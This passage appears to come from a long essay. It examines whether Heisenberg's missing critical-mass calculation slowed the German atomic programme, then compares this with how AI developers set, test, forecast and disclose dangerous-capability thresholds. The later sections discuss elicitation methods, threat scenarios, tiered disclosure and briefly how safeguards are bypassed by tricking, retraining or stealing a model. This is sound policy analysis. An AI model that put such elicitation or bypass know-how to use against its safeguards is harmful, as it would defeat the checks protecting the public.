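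Goudsmit, who had been Heisenberg's harshest critic, also told the mathematician Bartel van der Waerden, a friend of Heisenberg's, that the Germans had thought a bomb so difficult to build that it hardly troubled their consciences.

### Whether the physicists tried

Walker rejects both Goudsmit's account and the story of restraint. In his view, the scientists understood and accepted the aims of the project and made what progress they could, while the army decided against the industrial effort a bomb required. Before 1942 the Germans expected to win soon and had no use for a weapon that would take years, and after that it was too late.

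Heisenberg himself gave this explanation in a 1946 article, and Walker calls his summary excellent. But Heisenberg ended the article by implying that the physicists had held back for moral reasons. Walker finds no documents to support this and thinks it implausible, because the physicists had no reason to prevent something they knew could not happen before the end of the war. This objection is strong for 1942 and later, but weaker for early 1940, when Heisenberg finished his report without the figure, because nobody in Germany had yet shown that a bomb was out of reach.

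In his 2024 book, Walker leaves readers to decide whether the scientists tried to build atomic bombs. He writes that the state did not try, if trying means an industrial effort, but that the scientists did, if it means working as hard as possible with what was available. Popp and colleagues "disagree sharply" with the claim that the scientists worked that hard. During the war, German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by members of the project, and Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays, but nobody was studying how a bomb would work. Popp and colleagues write that we will "never know" whether the physicists were keeping a careful distance from a brutal regime.

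### The Copenhagen meeting

In September 1941 Heisenberg and Weizsäcker travelled to occupied Denmark for a conference at a German propaganda institute, and Heisenberg spoke privately with Bohr. Powers, writing in The New York Review of Books, regards it as settled that Heisenberg told Bohr atomic bombs were possible and that Germany had a programme. Heisenberg's motives for telling him are still disputed, and each side has used the meeting as evidence.

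Heisenberg described his conversation with Bohr to Jungk in January 1957. He recalled asking whether physicists were right to work on uranium in wartime, and then whether they might all agree not to attempt a bomb. He wrote that Bohr thought it hopeless to try to influence what physicists did in each country. Heisenberg conceded that such a pact would have favoured Hitler, because the Americans had a far better chance of building a bomb. He also warned that he might be misremembering, and he dated the visit to about the end of October, more than a month after it took place. In the version given by Gottstein, who asked him about it in 1969, Bohr broke off the conversation before Heisenberg could raise the idea of a pact.

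After reading the Danish edition of Jungk's book, Bohr drafted a letter to Heisenberg, *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, but never sent it. He wrote that Heisenberg had spoken vaguely but had left him with "the firm impression that, under your leadership, everything was being done" to develop atomic weapons. Both visitors had told him that Germany would win. Bohr had listened in silence, but he denied that he was shocked to learn a bomb was possible, which he had known for years. If anything had alarmed him, it was the news that Germany was racing to build one. Even so, he believed that the two men had come partly to make sure he was safe.

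Finn Aaserud, who introduced this draft and ten related documents in the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*, advises caution, although Bohr claimed to remember every word. Bohr wrote the documents at least sixteen years after the meeting, mostly in response to other people's accounts, and he repeatedly got the meeting's date wrong.

Others have suggested different purposes for the visit. Oppenheimer, quoted in Partisan Review (2003), thought Heisenberg had come to see whether Bohr knew anything the Germans did not. The mathematician Peter Lax took the same view in an exchange with Powers. Heisenberg's wife said he mainly wanted to prevent the use of atomic bombs on Germany. On her account, he was anxious about nuclear weapons but not necessarily opposed to a German one.

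Heisenberg and Bohr may both have been honest, since Heisenberg was writing about what he had meant and Bohr about what he had understood. But even if Heisenberg's account is entirely accurate, it does not explain why the figure is missing. They met about a year and a half after he had finished his report, and neither man mentions the critical mass in his account. Even if Heisenberg hoped that nobody would build a bomb, it does not follow that he avoided the calculation.

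### The story of restraint after the war

The claim of restraint goes back to the evening of 6 August 1945. In the American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts*, Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had not built a bomb because they "didn't want to do it, on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had wanted Germany to win. Hahn replied that he did not believe it, though he was thankful they had failed. Bagge later called it absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for all of them. Weizsäcker soon added that they had all thought a bomb impossible to finish during the war, which would largely explain why they did not build one, without any appeal to principle. Bernstein and Cassidy also point out that in 1940 he had volunteered an idea for a new bomb material to the army's weapons bureau.

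Max von Laue, the one prisoner who had never worked on fission, wrote in a 1959 letter that the group developed this version of events in conversations at table. According to this version, the physicists had not wanted the bomb, either because they could not have built it in time or because they did not want it at all. Weizsäcker led the discussions and Heisenberg was mostly silent. "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view," Laue wrote. In their agreed memorandum of 8 August, the prisoners said that a bomb had not appeared feasible with the technical means available in Germany.

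The Allies might condemn the German physicists for having worked for Hitler, and other Germans might blame them for having failed. Heisenberg told Hahn that people at home might say the physicists should have forced the authorities to provide the means for a bomb. Claiming that they had held back gave the physicists a defense to offer the Allies and spared them from looking incompetent, though some Germans could have taken it as an admission of treason.

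Heisenberg also hoped to lead German physics after the war, and Walker shows how his 1946 article changed between draft and publication. In the draft, he stated plainly that a reactor could produce material for explosives. The published version was vaguer and added that the physicists had not discussed how to do this in practice, which readers could take as a sign of deliberate restraint. Bagge and Diebner went further. According to Physics Today, when they published parts of Bagge's Farm Hall diary in 1957, they edited the entries to suggest that the Germans had never seriously thought of building a bomb. In the original, Bagge complained that some of Germany's "best physicists" did not "lift a finger" to help isolate uranium 235.

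Time and Gottstein both maintain that Heisenberg never claimed to have blocked the bomb on moral grounds. He did refuse to be called a resister, but he also wrote in the 1946 article that the physicists had used their influence to steer the research away from weapons. He therefore bears some responsibility for the legend that Jungk later spread.

Having a motive to claim a refusal does not make the claim false. Winterberg points out that saying "we could have built it but did not want to" would have been suicidal under a dictatorship, so wartime papers would probably not mention a refusal even if there had been one. This also makes the claim almost impossible to disprove.

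Heisenberg's more modest remarks are easier to believe. On the first evening, before the group had agreed on its version, he said that they had been "not 100% anxious" to build a bomb, and that at the bottom of his heart he was "really glad" the project was about a reactor. In 1948 he told van der Waerden that he would have considered it a crime to make atomic bombs for Hitler. Paul Rosbaud, a Berlin publisher who had spied for the British, believed that only ignorance had kept the Germans from handing Hitler a bomb "on a silver platter". Both men were guessing what the German physicists would have done if they had known how to build one.

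### What the evidence can tell apart

Another omission was that Hahn's group never searched for plutonium, although this was the obvious next step in its research. In the Physics Today letters, the chemist Günter Herrmann thought it unlikely that Hahn had avoided the search on purpose, because Hahn would surely have said so at Farm Hall or later. Hahn more probably thought the search hopeless, since American researchers with much stronger samples had already failed to detect the element.

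Herrmann's test is useful for Heisenberg too. Hahn had already said he was thankful that they had failed when the two talked alone on the night of 6 August, so Heisenberg had no reason to hide a moral refusal from him. Heisenberg said that they had not wanted Hitler to win, but when he explained why he had never worked out the critical mass, he gave only the practical reason. His explanation is the strongest evidence that he did not refuse, and it also counts against Rose's claim that he had done the calculation and got it wrong.

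We cannot tell from the evidence whether Heisenberg lacked interest or felt a reluctance that he never put into words. Either way, he would have left the same papers, with a great deal about reactors and cosmic rays and almost nothing about bombs. Both may have played a part, since someone who is glad to believe that a bomb is out of reach has little reason to check the figure that might prove him wrong. Frayn, who concluded that Heisenberg had not done the calculation, wrote in a passage quoted by Partisan Review that "the effects of real enthusiasm and real determination are incalculable". Probably the most anyone can show is that Heisenberg lacked enthusiasm, which falls short of the decision that the first premise requires.

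## Whether the missing number slowed the German programme

Even if Heisenberg did not work out the critical mass because it did not interest him, the lack of a figure could still have kept Germany from starting a bomb programme. This is plausible because British and American officials changed course after seeing an early estimate. However, the German decisions of 1942 are evidence against it. Army Ordnance already had a rough figure by then, and German officials still decided against a bomb because it would come too late.

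### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum and what followed

At the start of 1940 British officials had almost given up on uranium. Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare, had put the odds against a successful atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. George Thomson, a physicist who ran part of the uranium research, had failed to produce a chain reaction in natural uranium. In February he decided that the work was not worth continuing, and his committee was about to disband.

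Nobody had asked Frisch and Peierls for an estimate. As enemy aliens they could not join the secret radar research at the University of Birmingham, but uranium research was not yet secret, so Frisch was free to do it. When he wondered how much pure uranium 235 a bomb would need, the answer startled both men. They wrote it up in March 1940 in two parts, one on the physics and one on what such a weapon would do. They proposed that Britain's best defence was to develop the bomb before Germany did. Mark Oliphant, the head of their laboratory, took the memorandum to Tizard, who passed it on to Thomson. Thomson reconsidered, and a new committee, which he chaired and which was soon code-named MAUD, first met on 10 April.

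Peierls later said that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers if asked the right questions, and he thought the only unusual thing he and Frisch had done was to ask them. Besides the critical mass, the questions covered how powerful the explosion would be, how much industrial effort it would take to separate the material, and whether the military value would justify that effort. Officials therefore received an argument for a weapons project, and the critical mass made the rest of it believable.

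The estimate was too low. Frisch recalled in 1967 that he had used a very optimistic value for one of the inputs. American measurements in 1941 raised the figure, but it stayed in the range of kilograms, which was all Thomson's committee had needed to know to continue. The committee spent fifteen months checking the idea at four universities, at first with the universities' own money. In December 1940 Franz Simon, a German refugee physicist at Oxford, estimated that a separation plant would cost about £4 million and need 1,200 workers. In its final report, in July 1941, the committee put the cost at £5 million and suggested that the project could succeed in as little as two years.

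Five million pounds was about 20 million dollars at the wartime exchange rate. According to Popp and colleagues, the Americans eventually spent about 1.2 billion dollars on Oak Ridge, their uranium enrichment complex in Tennessee. A credible argument that the bomb was affordable had persuaded British officials to back it, but the cost estimate in that argument was too low by a factor of roughly sixty. An accurate forecast might have discouraged them.

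The United States is an informative case because it had a uranium committee for nearly two years before it had a crash programme. President Roosevelt set up the committee in October 1939, and it concentrated on power production. In May 1941 a review under the physicist Arthur Compton recommended a stronger effort, but it still described a bomb that would work with slow neutrons. Popp and colleagues find this strange, because Americans had been attending MAUD meetings. In August Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody was acting on the British findings. He won over the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and his lobbying led Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to take the British report to Roosevelt. The president approved the programme on 9 October 1941, two months before the country entered the war.

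This sequence suggests that a sound feasibility argument can make a large difference to a government that already has the physicists and the money. The approach of war must have contributed too. The British findings had little effect in Washington until Oliphant went there to argue for them, so a correct figure in a German file might also have gone unread.

Britain is a closer comparison to Germany. It was a European country at war, within range of enemy bombers, and its officials had a figure in kilograms from the spring of 1940 and took it seriously. When they considered building a bomb without American help, they found that it would be enormously expensive, set back other war projects, and probably come too late for the war in Europe. In August 1943 they merged their project with the American one. Having the figure early allowed Britain to start, but it was not enough for Britain to build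 its own bomb during the war.

### What German officials heard in 1942

The German army began to withdraw from the uranium project in December 1941, after its advance in the Soviet Union ran into trouble. Erich Schumann, who headed research at Army Ordnance, called a meeting about a new demand that the office concentrate on weapons that would yield results soon, which according to Popp and de Klerk meant within nine months. Schumann proposed returning the project to the Reich Research Council, and Emil Leeb, the general in charge of Army Ordnance, readily agreed. No atomic bomb project could have met a nine-month deadline, whatever the critical mass.

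Army Ordnance's long report of February 1942, which contained the estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms, came after this proposal. Its introduction and conclusion expressed hope for plutonium as an explosive, but its plan for future work was much more cautious. The physicists would first build a reactor that sustained a chain reaction, then turn it into a practical machine, perhaps for powering ships. The plan also included work on an explosive, but according to the report, its prospects could not yet be reliably assessed. An official who read the whole report would have learned that a bomb was possible in principle and roughly how much material it might take, but not when anyone could build one.

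The officials seem to have drawn their own conclusion about when a bomb could be ready. In Walker's account, the army's review that winter made clear that Germany could not produce atomic bombs in time to influence the war. Leeb wrote afterwards that his office had not expected one to be used during the war "with the available research resources". His wording leaves open whether more resources would have changed that expectation, and there is no sign that he asked.

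The Education Ministry, which was taking over the research, heard a more encouraging message. In his lecture of 26 February, part of a series the ministry sponsored, Heisenberg explained how to obtain fissile material. At Farm Hall he recalled that in the spring of 1942 the physicists first convinced the authorities that "it" could be done. He said large sums became available as a result, though they were large only by the standards of academic physics.

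Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, met the physicists on 4 June because he was looking for new weapons and some officers had become interested in an atomic bomb. Accounts of the advice he received differ. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* records only that Heisenberg expressed scepticism and that the idea was then dropped. *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, reports that the scientists told Speer they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years with existing resources. In an interview published by the town of Haigerloch, where the project's last reactor experiment took place, Heisenberg said that the physicists "hesitated very much to ask for too much money" and knew a bomb was impossible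 within two or three years.

Speer concluded that Germany would not have a bomb during the war, but he still offered to build cyclotrons at least as large as the American ones. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked the experience. Popp and de Klerk call this answer "completely nonsensical", because two German physicists had that experience. Gottstein writes that Speer also offered to support a small reactor project as a possible source of electricity. Popp and colleagues write that Speer went ahead with the V-2 rocket only after he had given up on the bomb. Germany was therefore still willing to start a very expensive weapons programme in mid-1942 if somebody promised results soon enough.

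The advice about timing was good. It estimated that a bomb would take three to five years from June 1942, which meant between mid-1945 and mid-1947. The Americans, with far greater resources and about three years of preliminary research, took three years from August 1942 to produce their first four bombs. Germany surrendered less than three years after Speer's meeting. A careful calculation of the critical mass would hardly have improved the forecast, and it could not have brought the date forward enough to matter.

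The two decisions of 1942 also suggest what difference a figure in kilograms would have made. Army Ordnance had such a figure in its own report and gave up the project. If the story of the pineapple is true, Speer and Field Marshal Milch heard that a bomb could be small and did not ask for one to be built. This evidence is limited, because neither the report's figure nor the pineapple remark came with the calculation and the estimate of industrial effort that British officials had. But a more complete document would have met the same objection, that a bomb would take too long to build.

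### What a German bomb would have required

Popp and colleagues estimate what Germany could have afforded by comparing the uranium project with two programmes that produced weapons, the Manhattan Project and the V-2. In 1940 the American economy was a little more than twice the size of Germany's, and a dollar was worth 2.5 marks. They infer that spending 2 billion marks strained Germany about as much as spending 2 billion dollars strained the United States. The table gives their figures, except for the staff of the German uranium project, which comes from Popp and de Klerk.

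| Programme | Cost | Workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project as a whole | 2 billion dollars | About 125,000 at its peak in 1944 |
| Oak Ridge, for uranium | 1.2 billion dollars | Construction crews of about 20,000 at each of its two largest plants |
| Hanford, for plutonium | 390 million dollars | 22,500 on average |
| Los Alamos, for bomb design | 74 million dollars | About 2,500 at its peak |
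| V-2 rocket | 2 billion marks | About 60,000 forced labourers and camp prisoners |
| German uranium project | 10 million marks | Fewer than 100 |

They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. Producing enriched uranium took about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using nearly one per cent of American electricity, equal to about three per cent of what Germany generated in 1943. Plants of that size would also have been easy targets for Allied bombers.

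The cost argument is the weakest part of this case. Popp and colleagues write that Oak Ridge cost three times as much as the V-2, but at their own exchange rate it cost about one and a half times as much. Germany spent 2 billion marks on the rockets and might have found 3 billion for a bomb its government believed in. The technical argument is stronger. None of the German work on separating uranium got beyond the experimental stage, and money could not have solved the problems quickly. Popp and colleagues therefore consider Heisenberg "entirely correct" to have thought a uranium bomb unachievable in wartime Germany, even though he had never worked out how much uranium it would take.

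Plutonium, by contrast, required no isotope separation. Hanford, the American plutonium site, cost about half as much as the V-2. That was almost a billion marks, roughly a hundred times what Germany spent on its entire uranium project, but Popp and colleagues think the regime could possibly have afforded it. They treat the V-2 workforce as the upper limit for a German bomb project and assume that the bomb project would also have relied on forced labour. A third of the prisoners and labourers who worked on the V-2 died.

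Germany was shorter of time than of money. German physicists learned from an American journal in the summer of 1940 that a reactor would produce the new element. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany would have needed several bombs by June 1944, when the Allies landed in Normandy, or by the end of that year at the latest. This left about four years. The Allies took more than five years from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to their first test, although Hanford faced no bombing campaign. Popp and colleagues therefore describe only a best case, in which a well-organised German project began by about mid-1940 and met no serious delays. Even then, they consider the probability of success "very low", though they do not rule it out.

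In 2023, Popp and de Klerk were more optimistic, suggesting that the first plutonium bombs might have cost Germany about 100 million marks. They spread the cost of the American plants over the 36 bombs a year those plants could eventually supply, then allowed for the cost of Los Alamos. But a country that wants only a few bombs still has to build the first reactors and the plant to extract the plutonium. Smaller facilities would have been cheaper, but not in proportion to their output, so the 2026 comparison with the whole cost of Hanford is a better guide.

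Popp is not neutral in the wider dispute. In *Mark Walker, Hitlers Atombombe* (2026), his review of the German edition of Walker's book, he compares himself to a defence lawyer who has to turn detective to find exonerating facts. This is a reason to be cautious about his reading of the physicists' conduct. It affects the feasibility study less, because the study's cost and labour figures come mainly from records of the American project.

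### Cost and time as the whole explanation

Many participants believed that cost and time had decided the programme's outcome. At Farm Hall Heisenberg said that the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. Max von Laue wrote to his son on 7 August 1945 that Germany would never have provided the money or the personnel, and that no physicist had seriously considered asking. Weizsäcker thought the Allies would have destroyed the factories even if the government had paid for them.

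These remarks date from the days after Hiroshima, when the physicists were learning what the Americans had spent. Heisenberg's figure of 120,000 is so close to the Manhattan Project's peak workforce that he probably took it from the news. The physicists may well have felt during the war that a bomb would be too expensive, but nobody in Germany is known to have produced a wartime estimate like Simon's, with a price and a number of workers.

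The expected cost of a bomb depended heavily on whether it needed kilograms or tons of uranium 235, which weakens the claim that cost decided the matter independently of the missing figure. The difference hardly matters for 1942, because the deadline alone ruled out a bomb. It could have mattered a great deal in 1940, when there was still time to start and nobody had given the army a reason to consider the cost.

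Popp and colleagues are referring to this earlier period when they call the lack of a German counterpart to the memorandum the greatest obstacle. In their view, the authorities could not commit large sums to a speculative project without a scientific account of how a bomb would work and what it would do. They also think Army Ordnance was reasonable never to consider a bomb programme seriously, given the poor chance of success. The two judgements are compatible if the missing document was the main obstacle to starting a programme, and time and industry were the main obstacles to finishing it.

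Walker (2014), in *Eine Waffenschmiede*, writes that Heisenberg and his colleagues worked on reactors and isotope separation knowing that these were two routes to an atomic bomb. But the army had no reason to think that either route was short enough to be worth paying for.

Other obstacles would have remained even with a good memorandum. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the German failure, a year before he joined Popp and de Klerk in stressing the missing document. The army's treatment of the project supports his explanation. In 1941 the army drafted ten of the younger employees at the Berlin physics institute, including almost all the doctoral students working directly on uranium. Germany shipped hundreds of tons of uranium compounds from occupied Belgium during the war, but none went to the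 project. Popp and de Klerk call the resulting lack of uranium an unnecessary hindrance to the experiments.

A persuasive figure might have changed these priorities, but only if Army Ordnance had been willing to act on it. Popp and de Klerk argue that Army Ordnance wanted to avoid a bomb programme because it feared that party leaders would force an expensive and hopeless project on it. If they are right, Leeb would probably have kept any German memorandum sent to him in his office, and its absence mattered less than the 2026 study suggests. Their evidence for this intention is indirect. In his memoirs, Leeb complains of political interference in weapons development but says very little about uranium.

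The physicists also had reason to keep an encouraging figure to themselves. Abraham Esau, who ran the project before and after the army did, warned them not to talk too much about a bomb. He said they might spend the next two years behind barbed wire and would be "lost" if they then had nothing to show. Oliphant took no comparable risk when he promoted the British findings in Washington.

### A correct figure in 1940, and another in 1942

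If Heisenberg had added a sound estimate in kilograms to the second part of his report, finished on 29 February 1940, Army Ordnance would have received it at about the time Frisch and Peierls were writing theirs. Karl Becker, who then headed Army Ordnance, was a trained chemist and president of the Reich Research Council, and he might have understood the estimate's importance. Becker killed himself in April, after the high command blamed his office for ammunition shortages. His successor, Leeb, was a career soldier with little interest in research.

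Two months later Germany defeated France. As Popp and colleagues point out, a bomb then seemed unnecessary, and nobody was thinking about what atomic weapons might add to German power. The British committee did most of its work while Britain was in danger of losing the war, and its members feared that Germany was working on a bomb too. German officials would have read the same physics expecting to win soon. The most likely result in 1940 would therefore have been a somewhat larger research project rather than a crash programme.

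A correct figure could even have sent the Germans in the wrong direction. It would have been an estimate for uranium 235, so the obvious conclusion would have been to build a uranium separation plant, as Simon and the MAUD Committee concluded. Germany could have spent years and a great deal of money on the kind of bomb that Popp and colleagues consider beyond its reach. To have any chance of success, the project would have had to put most of its effort into plutonium from the summer of 1940, before anyone had made a sample of it. Germany probably lacked the resources to pursue uranium and plutonium together, as the Americans did.

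Even if a correct figure in early 1940 had been certain to lead to a full programme by the middle of that year, the chance of a German bomb would have been only the chance that such a programme succeeded, which Popp and colleagues considered very low. This sets an upper limit on the effect, however German officials would have reacted. The true effect must be smaller, because Leeb's indifference and the victory over France made a full programme unlikely anyway. The limit depends on Popp and colleagues' judgement of what German industry could do. A more favourable judgement would raise it, but Britain's experience gives little reason for one.

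The effect on the programme's progress could have been larger. German and American reactor experiments were at a broadly similar stage until about mid-1942, although the Americans were working with far more material. With higher priority and a share of the Belgian uranium, the Germans might have achieved a self-sustaining reactor before the end of the war. The second premise is therefore plausible in the limited sense that Germany would have gone further towards a bomb.

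A serious bomb programme might not have helped Germany, because it would have competed with rockets and aircraft for money, labour and electricity. Heisenberg argued after the war that the Americans would have beaten Germany sooner if they had put their effort into aeroplanes and tanks instead of the bomb. This argument is stronger for Germany, which had less to spare and would probably not have got a bomb.

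A correct figure in early 1942 would have changed almost nothing. The army had already decided to give up the project, the physicists' estimate of how long a bomb would take was about right, and the best opportunity to start on plutonium had passed about eighteen months earlier. Speer might have approved a bigger budget, but no budget could have produced a bomb before May 1945. If the missing calculation mattered at all, it was in 1940 and 1941, when it could at most have reduced Germany's chance of a wartime bomb from very low to almost none.

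## What AI developers estimate, publish and hold back

An AI developer defines a capability threshold, tests a model against it and forecasts when a model will cross it. This requires an elicitation method and a detailed scenario of how somebody could use the capability to cause harm. The fourth premise reduces these judgements to a single figure that a developer, like Heisenberg, could leave uncalculated. A developer can publish parts of this work and hold back the rest, and the consequences depend on who reads the published parts.

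### Five kinds of information

| Information | A rival developer could | A malicious user could | A regulator could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the threshold | Adopt it, or set a laxer one | Learn which abilities worry developers | Check whether the developer keeps its promises |
| A model's result against it | See how far ahead or behind it is | Choose the most useful model to misuse | Decide whether safeguards are due |
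| Forecast of when a model will cross it | Speed up its own work, or prepare its own safeguards | Plan for the ability's arrival | Prepare defences in advance |
| Elicitation method | Get more out of its own models | Get more out of the same model | Judge whether a low score is believable |
| Detailed threat scenario | Test its own models for the same danger | Follow it as a plan | Decide which defences to fund |

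Publishing the definition of a capability threshold carries the least risk. Governments and researchers have warned for years that AI might help people make biological weapons, so a malicious user learns little from a company saying it shares the concern. Regulators need the definition to tell whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

Results are more sensitive, because they show that an ability exists and which model has it, but they are also what outsiders most need. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that well-documented results help governments avoid both too much caution and too little. Rivals read this material too. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on outside investigations of AI companies, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through publication, because sharing it privately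 is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they study other companies' reports for ways to train and monitor models safely, so a disclosure can help a rival become safer as well as faster.

A forecast is the closest of the five to what Frisch and Peierls gave the British government, since it concerns something that does not exist yet. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows how a developer might produce one. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote this template for companies whose models are less capable than the leading ones. The developer measures how test scores rise with the computing power used in training, then estimates how much more computing power would take a model past a threshold. It shares the forecasts with its chief executive, its staff and an outside auditor. Under the template, the developer need not publish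 the forecasts, but it should publish a timetable of security improvements matched to expected capabilities, from which a reader could guess much of the forecast.

Elicitation methods are the hardest to classify as something to publish or hold back. A regulator who does not know how hard the evaluators tried cannot tell an incapable model from a poorly tested one. But a technique that draws out a model's full ability in a test may work equally well for someone who wants to misuse the model.

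Threat scenarios are the most dangerous to publish, because a complete one describes who might attack, what steps they would take and where a model would help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, recommends in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that the full scenario be kept mostly private, even among trusted experts, if the possible harm is very great.

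### Why there is no single true value

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was too low, and American measurements could correct it because the critical mass is fixed by nature. AI developers choose their own capability thresholds, so they cannot find them by measurement.

Three companies have set different thresholds for the same danger, AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of progress. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, one test for the highest risk level was whether a new generation of models arrived in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defined one level as AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, without giving a number. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold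 and fall well short of another's. Anthropic has also revised its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and a rewording of the one for automated research.

Even with a fixed definition, the result depends on how the data are analysed. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. However, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models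 from other companies. When the threshold is a doubling, these choices determine whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and tentatively put the share at about 80 per cent.

Elicitation adds further uncertainty. Under METR's template, evaluators should try as hard as a malicious actor with full access to the model might, by retraining it for the task, improving its instructions, connecting it to useful tools and letting several copies work together. A model that fails after all this probably lacks the ability, but someone may later find a better method, so the template calls for new tests at least every six months. An unchanged model can therefore cross a threshold because its users have better tools. A critical mass also depends on conditions, but physicists can specify them and calculate their effect, whereas nobody can list in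 advance every tool that people will attach to a model.

Developers deal with this uncertainty by trying to rule abilities out. Evaluators choose tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability should be able to do, and check that the model cannot do them. Under METR's template, the developer publishes two scores for each threshold. If a model scores below the lower one, the developer is confident that it has not reached the threshold. The higher one is the developer's best guess at what a model that had reached the threshold would score. If a model scores between the two, the developer has to make a judgement.

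This method stops working once models pass all the tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but less confidently, partly because its best task-based tests had become too easy. Other evidence is less rigorous. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic asked staff how they used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that report and found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests and the absence of any public reports of the model automating research supported that conclusion.

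In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger biological safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models had crossed the relevant threshold. Neither company had established that its models had crossed it. A developer that makes a decision about risk on this basis may have no more exact figure to withhold.

Whether a model completes a particular task is a matter of fact, and so is whether it would enable a novice to build a weapon. Nobody can responsibly test the second directly, so developers use substitute tasks. They have to judge which tasks to use and how much the results show about the real danger.

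### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum's guidelines cover tests of whether AI models could help people misuse biology. They are a form of tiered disclosure and reflect the member companies' preliminary thinking. By default, they advise sharing information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

The public tier includes the research question, the general methods, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. A developer would publish a model's overall risk level before and after safeguards, along with one example question with any hazardous detail removed. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also receive full threat scenarios, detailed methods and detailed interpretations of the results. Only those responsible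 for dealing with a danger would see the most sensitive material, such as a specific weakness that lets users extract hazardous information from a named model. The developer could share that weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests telling the public how many hours evaluators spent improving a model's performance, or that they gave it tools, while keeping the details within trusted networks. None of the tiers includes forecasts.

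The Forum marks disclosure of many items as dependent on the results. Some experts argue that a developer should disclose more when it says a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim, and the evidence for it contains less harmful information. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum advises that researchers may choose to withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish only a general finding, such as the overall level of risk. Withholding details that would help an attacker is sensible, but this approach would give the public less evidence about models that developers consider dangerous than about those they consider safe.

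### Proposals for fuller reporting

In 2025 two groups of researchers proposed ways to make published results easier to check. One group, McCaslin and colleagues, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies while developing a standard called STREAM. It covers tests of chemical and biological abilities that use fixed sets of questions or tasks, and is used to assess how well a developer reports a test rather than how good the test is.

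Under STREAM, a report should state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the elicitation techniques. It should give the uncertainty in the scores and compare them with human performance, or explain why no comparison is possible. It should also state what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. STREAM includes predictions of near-term performance, which are not on the Forum's list.

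McCaslin and colleagues accept that some of these details could be hazardous. They want the developer to give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would know that someone outside the company had seen it.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test models both with and without their safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests may score badly on a dangerous task it is capable of doing. Its score with safeguards in place is therefore little guide to what would happen if somebody got around them by tricking the model, retraining it or stealing it. Developers still need that score to find out whether the safeguards work.

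Release decisions should consider both whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether it reliably refuses to use it. A company might offer a model that has the ability but reliably refuses through a monitored online service, but should not make the model available for download. If a model complies with dangerous requests but lacks the ability to help, releasing it may be safe for now, although its successor will need better safeguards.

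Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies' reports and found that few met this standard. OpenAI had compared versions of its o1 model with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of its models that rarely refused requests, but did not report how often they refused, and published no results with safeguards. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta publicly described its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in a single sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published no safety evaluation of its V3 model. These findings describe practice around the start of 2025, and some of the companies have published much more since. Bowen and colleagues recommended that companies disclose results both with and without safeguards to approved government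 bodies, even where security prevents full publication.

### What developers publish and redact

Google's published framework sets an alert level below each critical threshold. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks but not the critical threshold. Outsiders can learn from such reports roughly how close a model is to a threshold without seeing a description of an attack.

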